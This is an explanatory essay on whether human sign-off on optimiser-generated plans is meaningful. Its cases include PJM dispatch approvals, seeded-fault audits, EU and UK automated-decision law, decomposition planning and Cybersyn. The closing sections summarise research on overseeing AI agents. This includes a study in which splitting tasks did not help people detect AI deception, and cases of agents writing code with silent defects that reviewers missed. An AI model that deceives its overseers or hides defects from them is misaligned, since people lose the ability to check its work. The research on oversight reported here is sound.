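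The dispatchers may simply have been discarding false alarms. Suppose that the power stations can supply 93,700 megawatts in the next ten minutes and that PJM wants 3,000 of those in reserve. The three versions assume demand of 90,000, 90,500 and 91,000 megawatts, which would leave reserves of 3,700, 3,200 and 2,700. Only the last version shows a shortage. A dispatcher who expects demand of 90,500 would be right to approve the middle version. Josyula also counted a solution as a shortage if it left reserves less than 190 megawatts above the minimum, so PJM would still have had more than the minimum in some of these shortages.

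The less innocent explanation is that the dispatchers were holding down prices. When PJM sets prices from a solution that contains a shortage, the rules add a penalty that raises the price sharply. The high price encourages power stations to produce more and large customers to use less. A dispatcher who prefers to avoid declaring a shortage can choose a solution that assumes lower demand, so the price may not reflect a real shortage.

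The load bias is consistent with both explanations. In the same five months, 73% of the versions assumed less demand than the forecast, by an average of 843 megawatts, and 15% assumed more. Dispatchers may have learned that the forecast was usually too high, or they may have preferred low numbers. Comparing the demand they assumed with actual demand ten minutes later could show which explanation is right, as could checking how much reserve PJM had when dispatchers passed over a shortage. Josyula's counts don't include either check.

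The low approval rate therefore shows that dispatchers were using their judgement, but not that their judgement was good. Rejecting a solution that correctly warns of a shortage, for example, would be a mistake. Monitoring Analytics' *Five minute dispatch and pricing* (2019) said that PJM's manual left unclear who approved the solutions and what criteria they used. Without written criteria, an outsider can't tell a mistaken approval from a correct one.

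### Why PJM kept manual approval

The monitor's questions led to two years of negotiation. In March 2020, PJM and the monitor jointly proposed changes, one of which would have made approval partly automatic (PJM 2020). In July, DeVita told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, that the software would approve a solution itself if no dispatcher had approved one within five minutes.

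*Recap and Dispatch Methodology* (Baizman and D'Antonio, 2020) explained that the software would choose the same version the dispatcher had last approved. For example, if the dispatcher had last approved the lowest forecast of demand, the software would approve the lowest again. Dispatchers could switch the feature off if they saw bad data or a threat to the grid.

Carroll argued for caution in the affidavit. PJM has to recover within fifteen minutes if it loses its largest single source of power, and dispatchers may need to approve a new solution immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. PJM also serves about a third of the demand on the eastern grid, so it has to respond quickly to failures elsewhere.

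She also described a 2016 incident at another grid operator, whose market software failed and sent power stations invalid instructions that its dispatchers could not override. The operator ended up 3,227 megawatts short, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to 59.83. Carroll concluded that more automation makes dispatchers more likely to lose track of what is happening, and that they must be able to intervene when the software goes wrong.

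The second lesson supports an override more than manual approval. Under the proposal, PJM's dispatchers could have switched automatic approval off, which the operator's staff in 2016 apparently could not do. The first lesson is the better argument for approving by hand, because a dispatcher who has to choose a solution every five minutes has a regular reason to look at the grid. Carroll offered no measurements of how much this helps, and a choice that someone makes hundreds of times a day could easily become a habit.

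PJM seems not to have adopted automatic approval. Its new five-minute system started in November 2021, and Shah's description from 2024 still includes two minutes for review. The October 2025 manual says the optimiser runs automatically and some of its solutions are approved, but it describes no automatic approval. PJM did make a simpler change in June 2020, when it began running the optimiser every five minutes. It then used 90% of approved solutions to set prices, up from 76%, so prices matched the instructions to power stations more often.

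The default when nobody approves a plan matters as much as who approves it. If PJM can't approve a new solution, then under *Real-time Dispatch* (2022), a section of its tariff, the last approved one stays in force or dispatchers direct the power stations by hand. On a quiet night, a ten-minute-old plan is nearly as good as a new one, so a dispatcher with doubts can refuse with little harm. During a storm, the old plan gets worse every minute. Automatic approval would supply a newer plan, but a distracted or confused dispatcher would then approve it by doing nothing.

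### The reasons PJM published in 2026

PJM now publishes reasons for approving solutions with a shortage. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, March 2026) lists 34 such approvals for February, 12 of them on 9 February. The main reason on every date was that demand had exceeded the forecast, often close to the morning or evening peak.

Smith and Kimmel listed eight cases for June. Two came after a power station failed while imports and exports were also changing quickly, and one followed another unexpected loss of generation. The other five came on the evening of 29 June, when solar power fell faster than steam-driven power stations could replace it and a transmission line was at its limit.

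Outsiders can partly check these reasons, because meters record demand and the owner of a power station knows whether it failed. The reports are therefore an improvement on 2019, when the monitor had to ask what the criteria were. However, they explain only the shortages that dispatchers approved. The dispute in 2019 was about the 2,313 that they did not approve, and a list of approvals can't show whether dispatchers still pass over real shortages. That would require a similar list of rejected shortages, with the reserves that PJM turned out to have.

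### Lowering the limits in the model

The monitor's main criticism in 2026 was of something PJM does before the optimiser runs. When a line is at its limit and no power station can relieve it at any price, the optimiser has to let the flow exceed the limit. It then gives the line a shadow price equal to a penalty factor, which PJM's rules normally set at $2,000 per megawatt-hour. The shadow price affects the price of electricity, so in these cases part of that price comes from a number people chose rather than from the cost of fuel or any other resource.

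According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), PJM lowers the limits in the model, typically by 5%, to trigger the penalty. Suppose a line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts and PJM enters 950. If the flow is 970 and nothing can reduce it, the optimiser treats the line as overloaded and applies the penalty, even though it has 30 megawatts to spare.

The penalty factor made up $5.65 of the average real-time price of $50.73 per megawatt-hour in 2025, or 11.1%, up from 8.9% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it made up $14.75 of $72.54, or 20.3%. The monitor calculated that this added about $6 billion to the cost of electricity in those six months. Much of the increase came from the highest-voltage lines during a winter storm in January. The monitor counted 8,920 violations on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines over the same six months, and PJM had lowered the limit in 95% of them.

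The monitor claims that when PJM has lowered a limit, the penalty is wrong about 94% of the time, and that PJM should not lower limits without much better analysis. Some margin may be reasonable, because flows can change between runs and the predicted relief doesn't always arrive, as with the solar farm. But the margin doesn't have to be the same on every line, and PJM's routine 5% seems to come more from habit than from calculation. The monitor's objection seems strong unless PJM can show how often the margin has prevented a real overload.

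An approved plan can look normal even when someone has changed the problem given to the optimiser. The optimiser's answer is correct for a line that carries 950 megawatts, and an optimality certificate would confirm it. A reviewer has to compare the limits in the model with those of the real lines to find the difference. A count of overrides misses this kind of influence, as it does with the answers that Polish counsellors chose, so the record should also include every input that people changed, with the old value and the reason.

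### What dispatchers have that economic planners lack

PJM's dispatchers and the Soviet leaders both worked from a few figures, but those figures had very different support behind them.

| | PJM dispatch | Soviet five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver examined | A demand forecast and a few live measurements | A few totals for an economy with millions of products |
| Alternatives | Five versions in every run | Two versions of the first plan, both from Gosplan |
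| Time before results appeared | Minutes | Months or years |
| Outside scrutiny | An independent monitor that publishes its findings | None |

The short list of measurements works for PJM because the grid has physical quantities that show how well the whole plan is working. If supply falls short of demand anywhere on the eastern grid, the frequency drops, and every operator can see it. No single measurement shows this for an economy. Steel output can meet its target while the mines run out of equipment, and a reviewer who watches only the steel total will think the plan is working.

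The monitor's independence also matters more than its powers. Monitoring Analytics answers to FERC, not to PJM's managers, and it can see the solutions that dispatchers rejected as well as those they approved. It can only recommend changes, which PJM can decline. PJM has not adopted a 2014 recommendation to document how it calculates one kind of price. Still, the monitor's questions in 2019 led to changes in how PJM runs and prices its dispatch. Its figures also let outsiders dispute what the dispatchers do, whereas a Soviet economist who published similar figures about Gosplan would have risked prison.

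A government that approves machine-made economic plans could copy some of this. An optimiser can produce five versions of a plan almost as easily as one, but they are useful only if they differ in something the approver can judge, as the demand forecasts do. Five plans based on the same false report of the steel stock would all be wrong. The government could also appoint a monitor and give it the rejected plans, since a monitor costs far less than the mistakes it might find.

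Annual economic planning could not give the people approving plans feedback as quickly as electricity dispatch does. A dispatcher on a twelve-hour shift covers 144 five-minute periods and sees how most of them turn out before the shift ends. A minister who approves one plan a year would need 144 years to see as many results, and even then would rarely know whether the plan or the weather was responsible.

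## Testing whether an approval is real

An auditor can test whether an approval was effective without waiting for the plan's results, by giving the approver some plans with faults that the auditor already knows about.

### What the approval rate leaves out

The near-total compliance in Sierra Leone fits careful checking and no checking equally well. Any high approval rate has this problem, because it depends on both how good the optimiser is and how careful the approver is.

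An auditor needs to measure both the share of faulty plans that the approver refuses and the share of sound plans that the approver refuses, because someone who refused every plan would never sign a faulty one. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* makes the same distinction for airport screeners, who can find a threat, miss it, raise a false alarm or correctly clear a bag.

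### What a signature is worth

A seeded fault is an error that someone places in a plan on purpose to see whether the reviewer finds it. Suppose an auditor seeds one fault in each of 40 plans, and the approver refuses 6 of them, or 15%. The approver also refuses 2% of sound plans. If 2% of real plans are faulty, and the approver refuses those at the same rate as the seeded ones, then out of 1,000 real plans the approver would refuse about 3 of the 20 faulty ones and about 20 of the 980 sound ones.

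| | Faulty | Sound | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Signed | 17 | 960.4 | 977.4 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The chance that a signed plan is faulty is therefore

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.85}{0.02 \times 0.85 + 0.98 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.017}{0.9774} \approx 1.7\%.$$

Before review, a plan had a 2% chance of being faulty. The approver signs 85% of faulty plans and 98% of sound ones, so the approval is slightly more than nominal. Out of every 1,000 plans, it stops only 3 of the 20 faulty ones and holds up about 20 sound ones.

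When faults are rare, approval multiplies the chance that a plan is faulty by roughly $(1-c)/(1-f)$, where $c$ is the share of faulty plans the approver refuses and $f$ is the share of sound plans the approver refuses. For this approver, the result is 0.85/0.98, or about 0.87. To halve the chance of a fault, the approver would have to refuse about 51% of faulty plans instead of 15%.

Forty seeded plans give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 29%, so the chance of a fault in a signed plan could be from about 1.5% to 1.9%. Estimating the catch rate to within five percentage points would take about 200 seeded plans. A short test is better at showing that an approver is poor than that one is good. Someone who signs all ten of ten seeded plans probably catches fewer than 26% of such faults, but someone who refuses all three of three might still catch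 as few as 37%.

An agency that approves four plans a year would need ten years to test 40, even if it seeded every one. Sierra Leone's agency could instead treat each product's allocation as a separate plan. With 70 products and four quarters, it would have 280 plans a year, and seeding one in seven would give it 40 tests in a year.

### How airports plant faults

Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that X-ray screeners get little feedback from them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a threat to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener finds it. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners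 at one European airport found 88% of the images. Earlier studies reported between about 80% and 90%.

Some of those images are easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of the airport's test images, they found something unrealistic in 34% of them. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners found such flaws in 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag. A screener who learns to spot the fakes can score well without being good at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners saw nothing unrealistic in the other two-thirds of the images.

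Seeded faults can also improve the performance they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. To counter this, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search a screen of letters and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. After each extra trial, the students saw where the target had been. In one experiment with 32 people, the extra trials raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%.

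In another experiment, the students searched for two letters. When one of them never appeared in the extra trials, they got no better at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials had drawn their attention to shapes like the frequent target, and they did not inspect more of the screen. If an auditor only seeds wrong quantities, an approver may likewise get better at finding those, which would raise the catch rate, but no better at noticing the worst faults, such as an objective that leaves out a polluted river.

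Becker and colleagues also list remedies that had failed to solve the problem, including making people wait before they answer. An agency that forces approvers to keep a plan open for an hour might gain just as little.

The airport's 88% doesn't show how well officials would do. Screeners see thousands of bags and know what a gun looks like, but an official may see only a few plans a year and have no clear idea what a bad one looks like.

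### Making a realistic fault

An auditor can introduce a known fault into a plan without understanding all of it. The crude method is to edit one line of the finished plan, but the edited line usually conflicts with the rest. If the auditor raises one clinic's delivery from 20 treatments to 60 and changes nothing else, the deliveries add up to more than the stock. A reviewer who adds up the column will find the fault without knowing anything about clinics.

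Corrupting the input data and running the optimiser again works better. Suppose two clinics share 100 treatments, and the forecast is 40 patients at the first and 80 at the second. The auditor swaps the two figures, so the optimiser sends 80 treatments to the first clinic and 20 to the second. All the totals are still right, and an optimality certificate would be valid. But if the original forecast is accurate, 60 people will go without treatment, compared with 20 under the best plan. The auditor therefore knows what the fault is and how much harm it would do.

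The auditor can also delete a constraint, such as a rule against closing two neighbouring depots at once, or repeat an error from an old plan. Old errors are realistic, though an experienced approver may remember them. Reporting the catch rate separately for each kind of fault shows which kinds the approver misses. If 20 of the 40 seeded plans had wrong quantities, 20 had a missing constraint, and all six refusals came from the first group, the approver caught 30% of the wrong quantities and none of the missing constraints.

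Since nobody fully understands the plan, it may already contain a fault that the auditor doesn't know about. An approver who refuses the plan because of that fault hasn't found the one the auditor seeded. Approvers should therefore give their reasons before the auditor reveals anything, and the auditor should count a catch only if the reason identifies the seeded fault. Some refusals of supposedly sound plans may also turn out to be right. Auditors can't seed faults that nobody has imagined, so the catch rate probably overstates how well the approver would do against unfamiliar faults.

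### Keeping a seeded plan from being carried out

Unlike an image of a gun, a seeded plan could leave a clinic without medicine if a warehouse acts on it. The safest arrangement is for the warehouse to act on a plan only when it has both the approver's signature and a code from the auditor, who issues codes only for sound plans. Once the approver has decided on a seeded plan, the auditor reveals the fault, withdraws the plan and submits the sound version for approval. Giving the warehouse a list of plans to block would be riskier, because a seeded plan missing from the list would go out, whereas a sound plan missing its code would only be late.

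The schedule has to leave time for the second review. Where it can't, as in electricity dispatch, it is better to run the test in a simulator. The auditor also has to be ready for questions. If an approver phones a clinic about an odd delivery, the auditor should count the call as a catch, because a good reviewer would make it, and end the test before the clinic starts preparing for the wrong delivery.

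### Other ways to test an approval

Three other measures can supplement seeded faults, and people can game all four.

| Measure | How to collect it | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded faults refused | An auditor plants faults and records each decision and its reason | The auditor picks easy faults, or somebody warns the approver |
| Time spent against plan size | The approval software logs how long the approver has each part of the plan open | The approver leaves the plan open and does something else |
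| Whether refusals track real faults | Independent experts examine random samples of signed and refused plans | The approver refuses plans over trivial errors, or sends bad ones back unofficially |
| Predictions of the plan's effects | The approver predicts how the plan would change in new conditions, and the auditor reruns the optimiser | The supplier coaches the approver on likely questions |

The time an approver spends on a plan is the easiest measure to collect, but also the weakest. Someone who signs Sierra Leone's quarterly plan after 20 minutes can't have read it all, but they may have spent the time sensibly, checking each district's total. A more informative test is whether the approver spends longer on plans that have changed a lot since the previous one.

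Comparing refusals with real faults comes closest to measuring what the public cares about, but it requires many plans. If 2% of plans are faulty, experts who examine 100 will find about two faulty ones, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the approver catches faults. The experts must also examine both signed and refused plans, unlike Michigan's review, which covered only findings of fraud.

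People may also refuse plans for reasons other than faults in them. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where a risk score could lead to a recommendation for an alternative to prison. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation, and the state counted either choice as compliance with its guidelines. Judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Researchers could not see this in the compliance figures and found it only by analysing the sentences.

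An auditor can test whether an approver understands a plan by asking for predictions. The factory with 24 units of steel and 6 of labour made 3 units of its first product and 1.5 of its second. The auditor could ask what the best plan would be with only 20 units of steel. The factory should then make 2 units of each, which is more of the second product despite having less steel. An approver who expects output of both to fall doesn't understand how the products compete for resources.

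Lumbroso proposes a similar test for AI agents. A reader who sees only the record of an agent's decision predicts whether a particular change to the task would alter the decision. An evaluator then runs the agent with and without the change. Some of the changes, such as a new colour scheme for an app, should make no difference. The evaluator chooses the changes after the agent has written its record, which makes it harder for the agent to prepare a convincing but false explanation. An auditor could likewise guard against coaching by choosing the questions late.

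Lumbroso works through an example but reports no trial, so it isn't known how well the method detects careless approvals. Predictions also test whether approvers understand the plan, rather than whether they have checked it. An approver might know exactly what a steel shortage would do and still not notice that the stock figure is false. Some approvers may believe the supplier's account without checking it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly cite experienced programmers who treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

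### What the law counts as human involvement

Data protection law has tests of whether a person really made a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

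A human signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, warned that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The ICO was right not to judge reviewers by agreement alone, and their results on seeded faults are one way to show that the assessment was genuine.

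The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test is therefore how much the score influences the outcome, even if a person at the lender formally decides.

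Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this for each decision.

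These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes EU amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The reforms also allow more automated decisions than before, as long as organisations provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

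Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) to be meaningful, the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, have enough training to understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant data into account. Every decision needs this review, so occasional spot checks don't count. Having designed the system doesn't count either. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026 and took over the task of writing a statutory code, which Mondaq did not expect to take effect until 2027.

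An approver could meet all five criteria and still sign 85% of faulty plans, because none of the criteria requires evidence that the approver catches errors. Organisations' own reports of their checking don't provide that evidence either. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but those figures don't show how many errors the checking finds.

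### How far these rules reach an economic plan

The GDPR and the UK rules protect people from decisions about them as individuals, as the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) states explicitly. A plan that sends 20 treatments to a clinic may determine whether a patient there gets medicine, but it contains no decision about that patient and may use no personal data. Article 22 would probably not apply to it, even if it harmed many people.

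A plan that sets payments for a million named households contains a million decisions about individuals. Under the ICO's draft, each decision would need a human review to avoid counting as solely automated. At one minute each, the reviews would take one person nearly 16,700 hours, or about ten years of work. A single signature on the whole plan would not amount to a review of each decision, so the agency would have to treat the payments as automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

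Many plans fall between these two cases. Suppose a plan gives each district a quota of hospital places, and a program later uses the quota to turn patients away. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the quota might count as part of an automated decision, since the program relies on it completely. But the ruling concerned a score for one person, so a court might not extend it to a quota for a whole district.

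The UK guidance could create a loophole. It says that a system which merely applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's system that accepts only certain payment cards, is not making a decision of its own. If a minister signs an optimiser's plan, an agency could claim that the quotas are now rules set by a human, even though the minister couldn't evaluate them. But the guidance refers to simple rules, so a regulator would have good grounds to reject that claim for a plan with thousands of quotas.

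The AI Act covers particular uses of AI, whether or not they involve a decision about an individual. Its high-risk list includes safety components in the electricity supply and systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, but it has no general category for allocating resources. An optimiser that divides medicine among clinics therefore probably falls outside Article 14's human oversight requirement. A classical solver may not count as AI, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some mathematical optimisation from the Act's definition.

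## Dividing the plan into parts that people can judge

An approver who misses most of the seeded faults may have too much to judge. One remedy is plan decomposition, which divides a plan into smaller problems that people judge separately, then uses a rule to rejoin the parts.

The two classical methods date from a time when computers couldn't hold the equations for a whole economy. Kornai (1975), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, reports that the limit in Hungary was about 100 constraints in the mid-1960s and rose to about 2,000 within eight years. Solvers now handle far larger problems without splitting them up, so the main reason to divide a plan today is to help the people who review it.

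### Sending out prices

*Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) described a method in which a centre sends prices to the parts of an organisation, such as the sectors of an economy, and receives proposals in return.

1. The centre announces a price for each resource that the sectors share.
2. Each sector works out its best plan at those prices, within its own limits, and sends it to the centre as a proposal.
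3. The centre finds the best mix of all the proposals so far, old and new, that stays within the shared supply. The same calculation gives it new prices.
4. They repeat the cycle until no sector can offer a proposal that improves the mix. In a linear model, this takes a finite number of rounds.

Suppose that sectors A and B share 10 units of steel. A little more steel is worth $12 - a$ per unit to A when A has $a$ units, and $8 - b$ per unit to B when B has $b$ units. Each sector asks for steel until more would be worth less than the price.

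| Price of steel | A asks for | B asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

At a price of 6, the sectors leave 2 units of steel unused, and at 4 they ask for 2 too many. The centre finds the next price by comparing these proposals. For each sector, the larger request provides 2 more units than the smaller one and adds 10 in value, so extra steel is worth 5 a unit. At that price, the requests add up to exactly 10. A gets 7 units, worth $12 \times 7 - 7^2/2 = 59.5$, and B gets 3, worth $8 \times 3 - 3^2/2 = 19.5$. The total is 79, and no other split is worth more to the two sectors.

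A's reviewer can judge A's request without knowing anything about B. They have to check whether A can carry out its plan with 7 units of steel, and whether the last of those units adds about 5 in value. The central reviewer sees one price and two requests, and has to check that the requests together don't exceed the supply and that the supply figure is correct.

*Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no set of prices will lead separate divisions to choose what is best for the whole. Suppose there are 10 units of steel. Division B can use 6 units, worth 7 each, and division A can use up to 8, worth 5 each. The best plan gives 6 units to B and the remaining 4 to A, and the price is 5. But at that price A does equally well with any amount from 0 to 8, so the centre has to tell A to take 4. A's reviewer can't tell from the price whether 4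 is right.

### Sending out quotas

Kornai and Liptak's *Two-Level Planning* (1965) reversed what the centre and the sectors send each other. The centre gives each sector a quota of every shared resource, and the sector replies with a shadow price for each. Kornai says the method partly imitates ordinary Hungarian planning, in which the National Planning Board sent provisional targets to the sectors, which filled in the details and proposed changes.

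If the centre starts by giving A and B 5 units of steel each, A reports a shadow price of 7 and B reports 3, so steel should move from B to A. The centre drafts an extreme plan that gives all 10 units to A, then averages it with the earlier quotas so that the plan doesn't swing between extremes. It also averages each sector's price reports over all the rounds so far. In this example, these rules give the following quotas.

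| Round | A's quota | B's quota | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

B reports the higher price from round 2, but A's average stays higher until after round 3, so A's quota keeps growing for two more rounds. In round 5 the reports match, so moving steel either way would gain nothing and the centre can stop. If it kept averaging, the quotas would swing past the best split again. Kornai later found the method too slow for real calculations.

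A sector's reviewer has to judge whether the sector can do its job with its quota, and whether the shadow price it reports is believable. The centre compares the shadow prices that different sectors report for the same resource. Kornai thought this comparison simple enough to do without a computer. A minister can understand that steel is worth 7 in one sector and 3 in another without knowing anything about either sector.

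Both methods depend on honest reports. Suppose A claims its steel is worth $14 - a$ per unit instead of $12 - a$. It then gets 8 units and B gets 2, which reduces the total value from 79 to 78. If A gets its steel free, it gains 4.5 from the lie. Kornai imagined charging each sector the price it reports, so that a sector that inflated its reports would run at a loss. A would then pay 6 per unit, and its value after payment would fall from 24.5 to 16. But once A has to pay, it can gain by understating. If it claims a value of $10 - a$, it gets 6 units at a price of 4 and has 30 left after payment. The centre therefore needs its own evidence about what A does with steel.

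Kornai warned against treating these methods as recipes for running an economy. All the versions he knew assumed that there was no uncertainty, that producing more of something never lowered its unit cost, that information passed between levels undistorted, and that everyone shared the same goal.

### How every part can pass review

Suppose now that each unit of steel A uses does harm worth 6 to people outside both sectors, perhaps through smoke from its furnaces.

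| | A's steel | B's steel | Value to A and B | Harm to others | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved split | 7 | 3 | 79 | 42 | 37 |
| Best split | 4 | 6 | 70 | 24 | 46 |

All the reviewers did their jobs correctly. The last unit of steel is worth 5 in each sector, and the requests match the supply. The approved plan is still worth 9 less than the best one. Checking either sector's accounts more carefully would not reveal this shortfall, because the harm appears in neither set of accounts.

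Prices can reflect the harm once somebody knows about it. If the centre charges A an extra 6 for each unit, the price of steel falls to 2, A asks for 4 units and B asks for 6. The charge doesn't have to be exact. With a charge of 4, which underestimates the harm by a third, each sector would take 5 units and the net value would be 45, only 1 less than the best. Overlooking the harm entirely would leave the net value 9 below the best.

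### Reviewing by level of detail

An agency can also divide a plan by level of detail. A minister reviews national totals, regional officials review district totals, and district managers review individual clinics. Each has a table small enough to review, and the minister sees the balance between regions, which no district manager can see.

Faults that cancel out disappear from the higher tables. If a plan gives one clinic 80 treatments and another 20 when it should have done the reverse, the district total is still 100. Averages can hide a more serious fault. Suppose that people in 100 villages each live 8 kilometres from a clinic. A new plan reduces this to 6 kilometres for 95 villages but raises it to 26 for the other five. The average falls from 8 to 7 kilometres, so a minister who sees only the average will think the plan is an improvement. Showing the longest distance next to the average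 would expose the problem.

People who check the work of AI agents also have to choose how much detail to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on how to present an agent's work. People who saw a long display of the agent's steps, with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. A new design instead showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A better summary could likewise make a minister more confident without making their judgment more accurate, which could make approval less reliable.

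### Reporting only exceptions

Reviewers can save more time by looking only at what seems unusual. Chile's socialist government planned to manage its nationalised industries this way between 1971 and 1973. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and was struggling to manage them.

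Factories were to send production figures every day by telex, a network of linked teleprinters, to a single mainframe computer. Its software would detect significant changes and predict whether each was the start of a trend, a lasting jump or a blip. Beer expected this to replace long monthly and yearly reports, so the government could concentrate on the industries in most trouble. Researchers first had to study every nationalised enterprise, choose which figures to monitor and set acceptable ranges for them.

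The choice of where to set alarms determines which faults stay hidden. Suppose an alarm sounds when a factory receives 5% less coal than it needs. A plan that leaves all 1,000 factories 4% short sets off no alarm, although the missing coal would supply 40 factories. A tighter limit would catch the shortage, but if ordinary variation pushes one factory in twenty past it each day, officials will get 50 false alarms a day. An alarm on the national total would work better, because ordinary variation at different factories largely cancels out while a shared shortage adds up.

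Exception reporting also misses anything nobody measures. If the software monitors only a factory's output, it will never raise an alarm about the factory's smoke. Beer wanted factory workers to help design the models because they knew the plants best, and their help might have supplied some of the missing measurements. *Project Cybersyn*, a separate page of notes on the system, adds that he liked the idea of meters that members of the public could turn to show how satisfied they were. Such meters could reveal harm to people outside every sector, but not which decision had caused it.

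Chile never properly tested exception reporting. The computer centre sent out the first results in March 1972 from a temporary version of the software, when the permanent version was still far from ready. In October, truck owners began a national strike, and the government used the telex network to find open roads and direct fuel and raw materials to where people needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Its success in the strike is evidence that fast communication helped, but it doesn't show whether automatic alarms would work.

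Flores came to believe that the system could not deal with Chile's larger problems, such as runaway inflation, hoarding, falling copper prices and a lack of foreign credit, none of which were confined to a single factory. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

Someone reviewing a plan before it takes effect also has no results to monitor. The software can only compare the plan with earlier plans or with what seems normal, so it would miss a line that is harmful because it hasn't changed, such as the usual delivery during an epidemic.

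### What AI researchers have found

AI researchers became interested in dividing tasks because they expected AI systems to produce work that people could not judge as a whole. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed supervising difficult tasks by breaking them into many easier ones. In 2021 another group applied the idea to books, with a model that summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries.

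In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, split questions into subtasks, answered each one and stated how confident it was. People saw all the subtasks and answered those on which the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into one. The 191 questions used came from those on which the model had been least confident.

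Division raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It made no difference on any of three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues think division helps when the subtasks are independent. They suggest that on the deception questions, the model had divided up the subject matter of a conversation, which didn't help people judge whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

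The gains are promising but uncertain, because each comes from about 30 questions or fewer. People also saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks, so some of the improvement may have come from copying them. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the same whole questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. Their accuracy did not improve significantly on the questions the model got wrong.

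Some parts of a divided task may still be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on research into whether AI systems are safe, points out that experts may disagree about a subtask such as how much weight to give one experiment. It argues that division still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that the verdicts are hard to combine when their uncertainties are related.

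Suppose ten reviewers are each 95% sure that their own part of a plan is sound. If faults in different parts are unrelated, the chance that the whole plan is sound is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If all ten parts depend on the same demand forecast and can only fail together, the chance is 95%. If the faults never occur together, the chance is 50%. An approver who receives ten favourable reports therefore needs to ask what the reviewers relied on as well as how confident they were.

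Even a small part can contain a fault that ordinary checks don't reveal. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which an AI agent wrote code with a defect that produced no warning. In one task, people asked an agent to total a customer's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Running the example again might not have exposed the mistake. People did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its work. They resolved 26 of the defects with checks suited to the task. Giving reviewers smaller parts may therefore help little unless they know what to look for.

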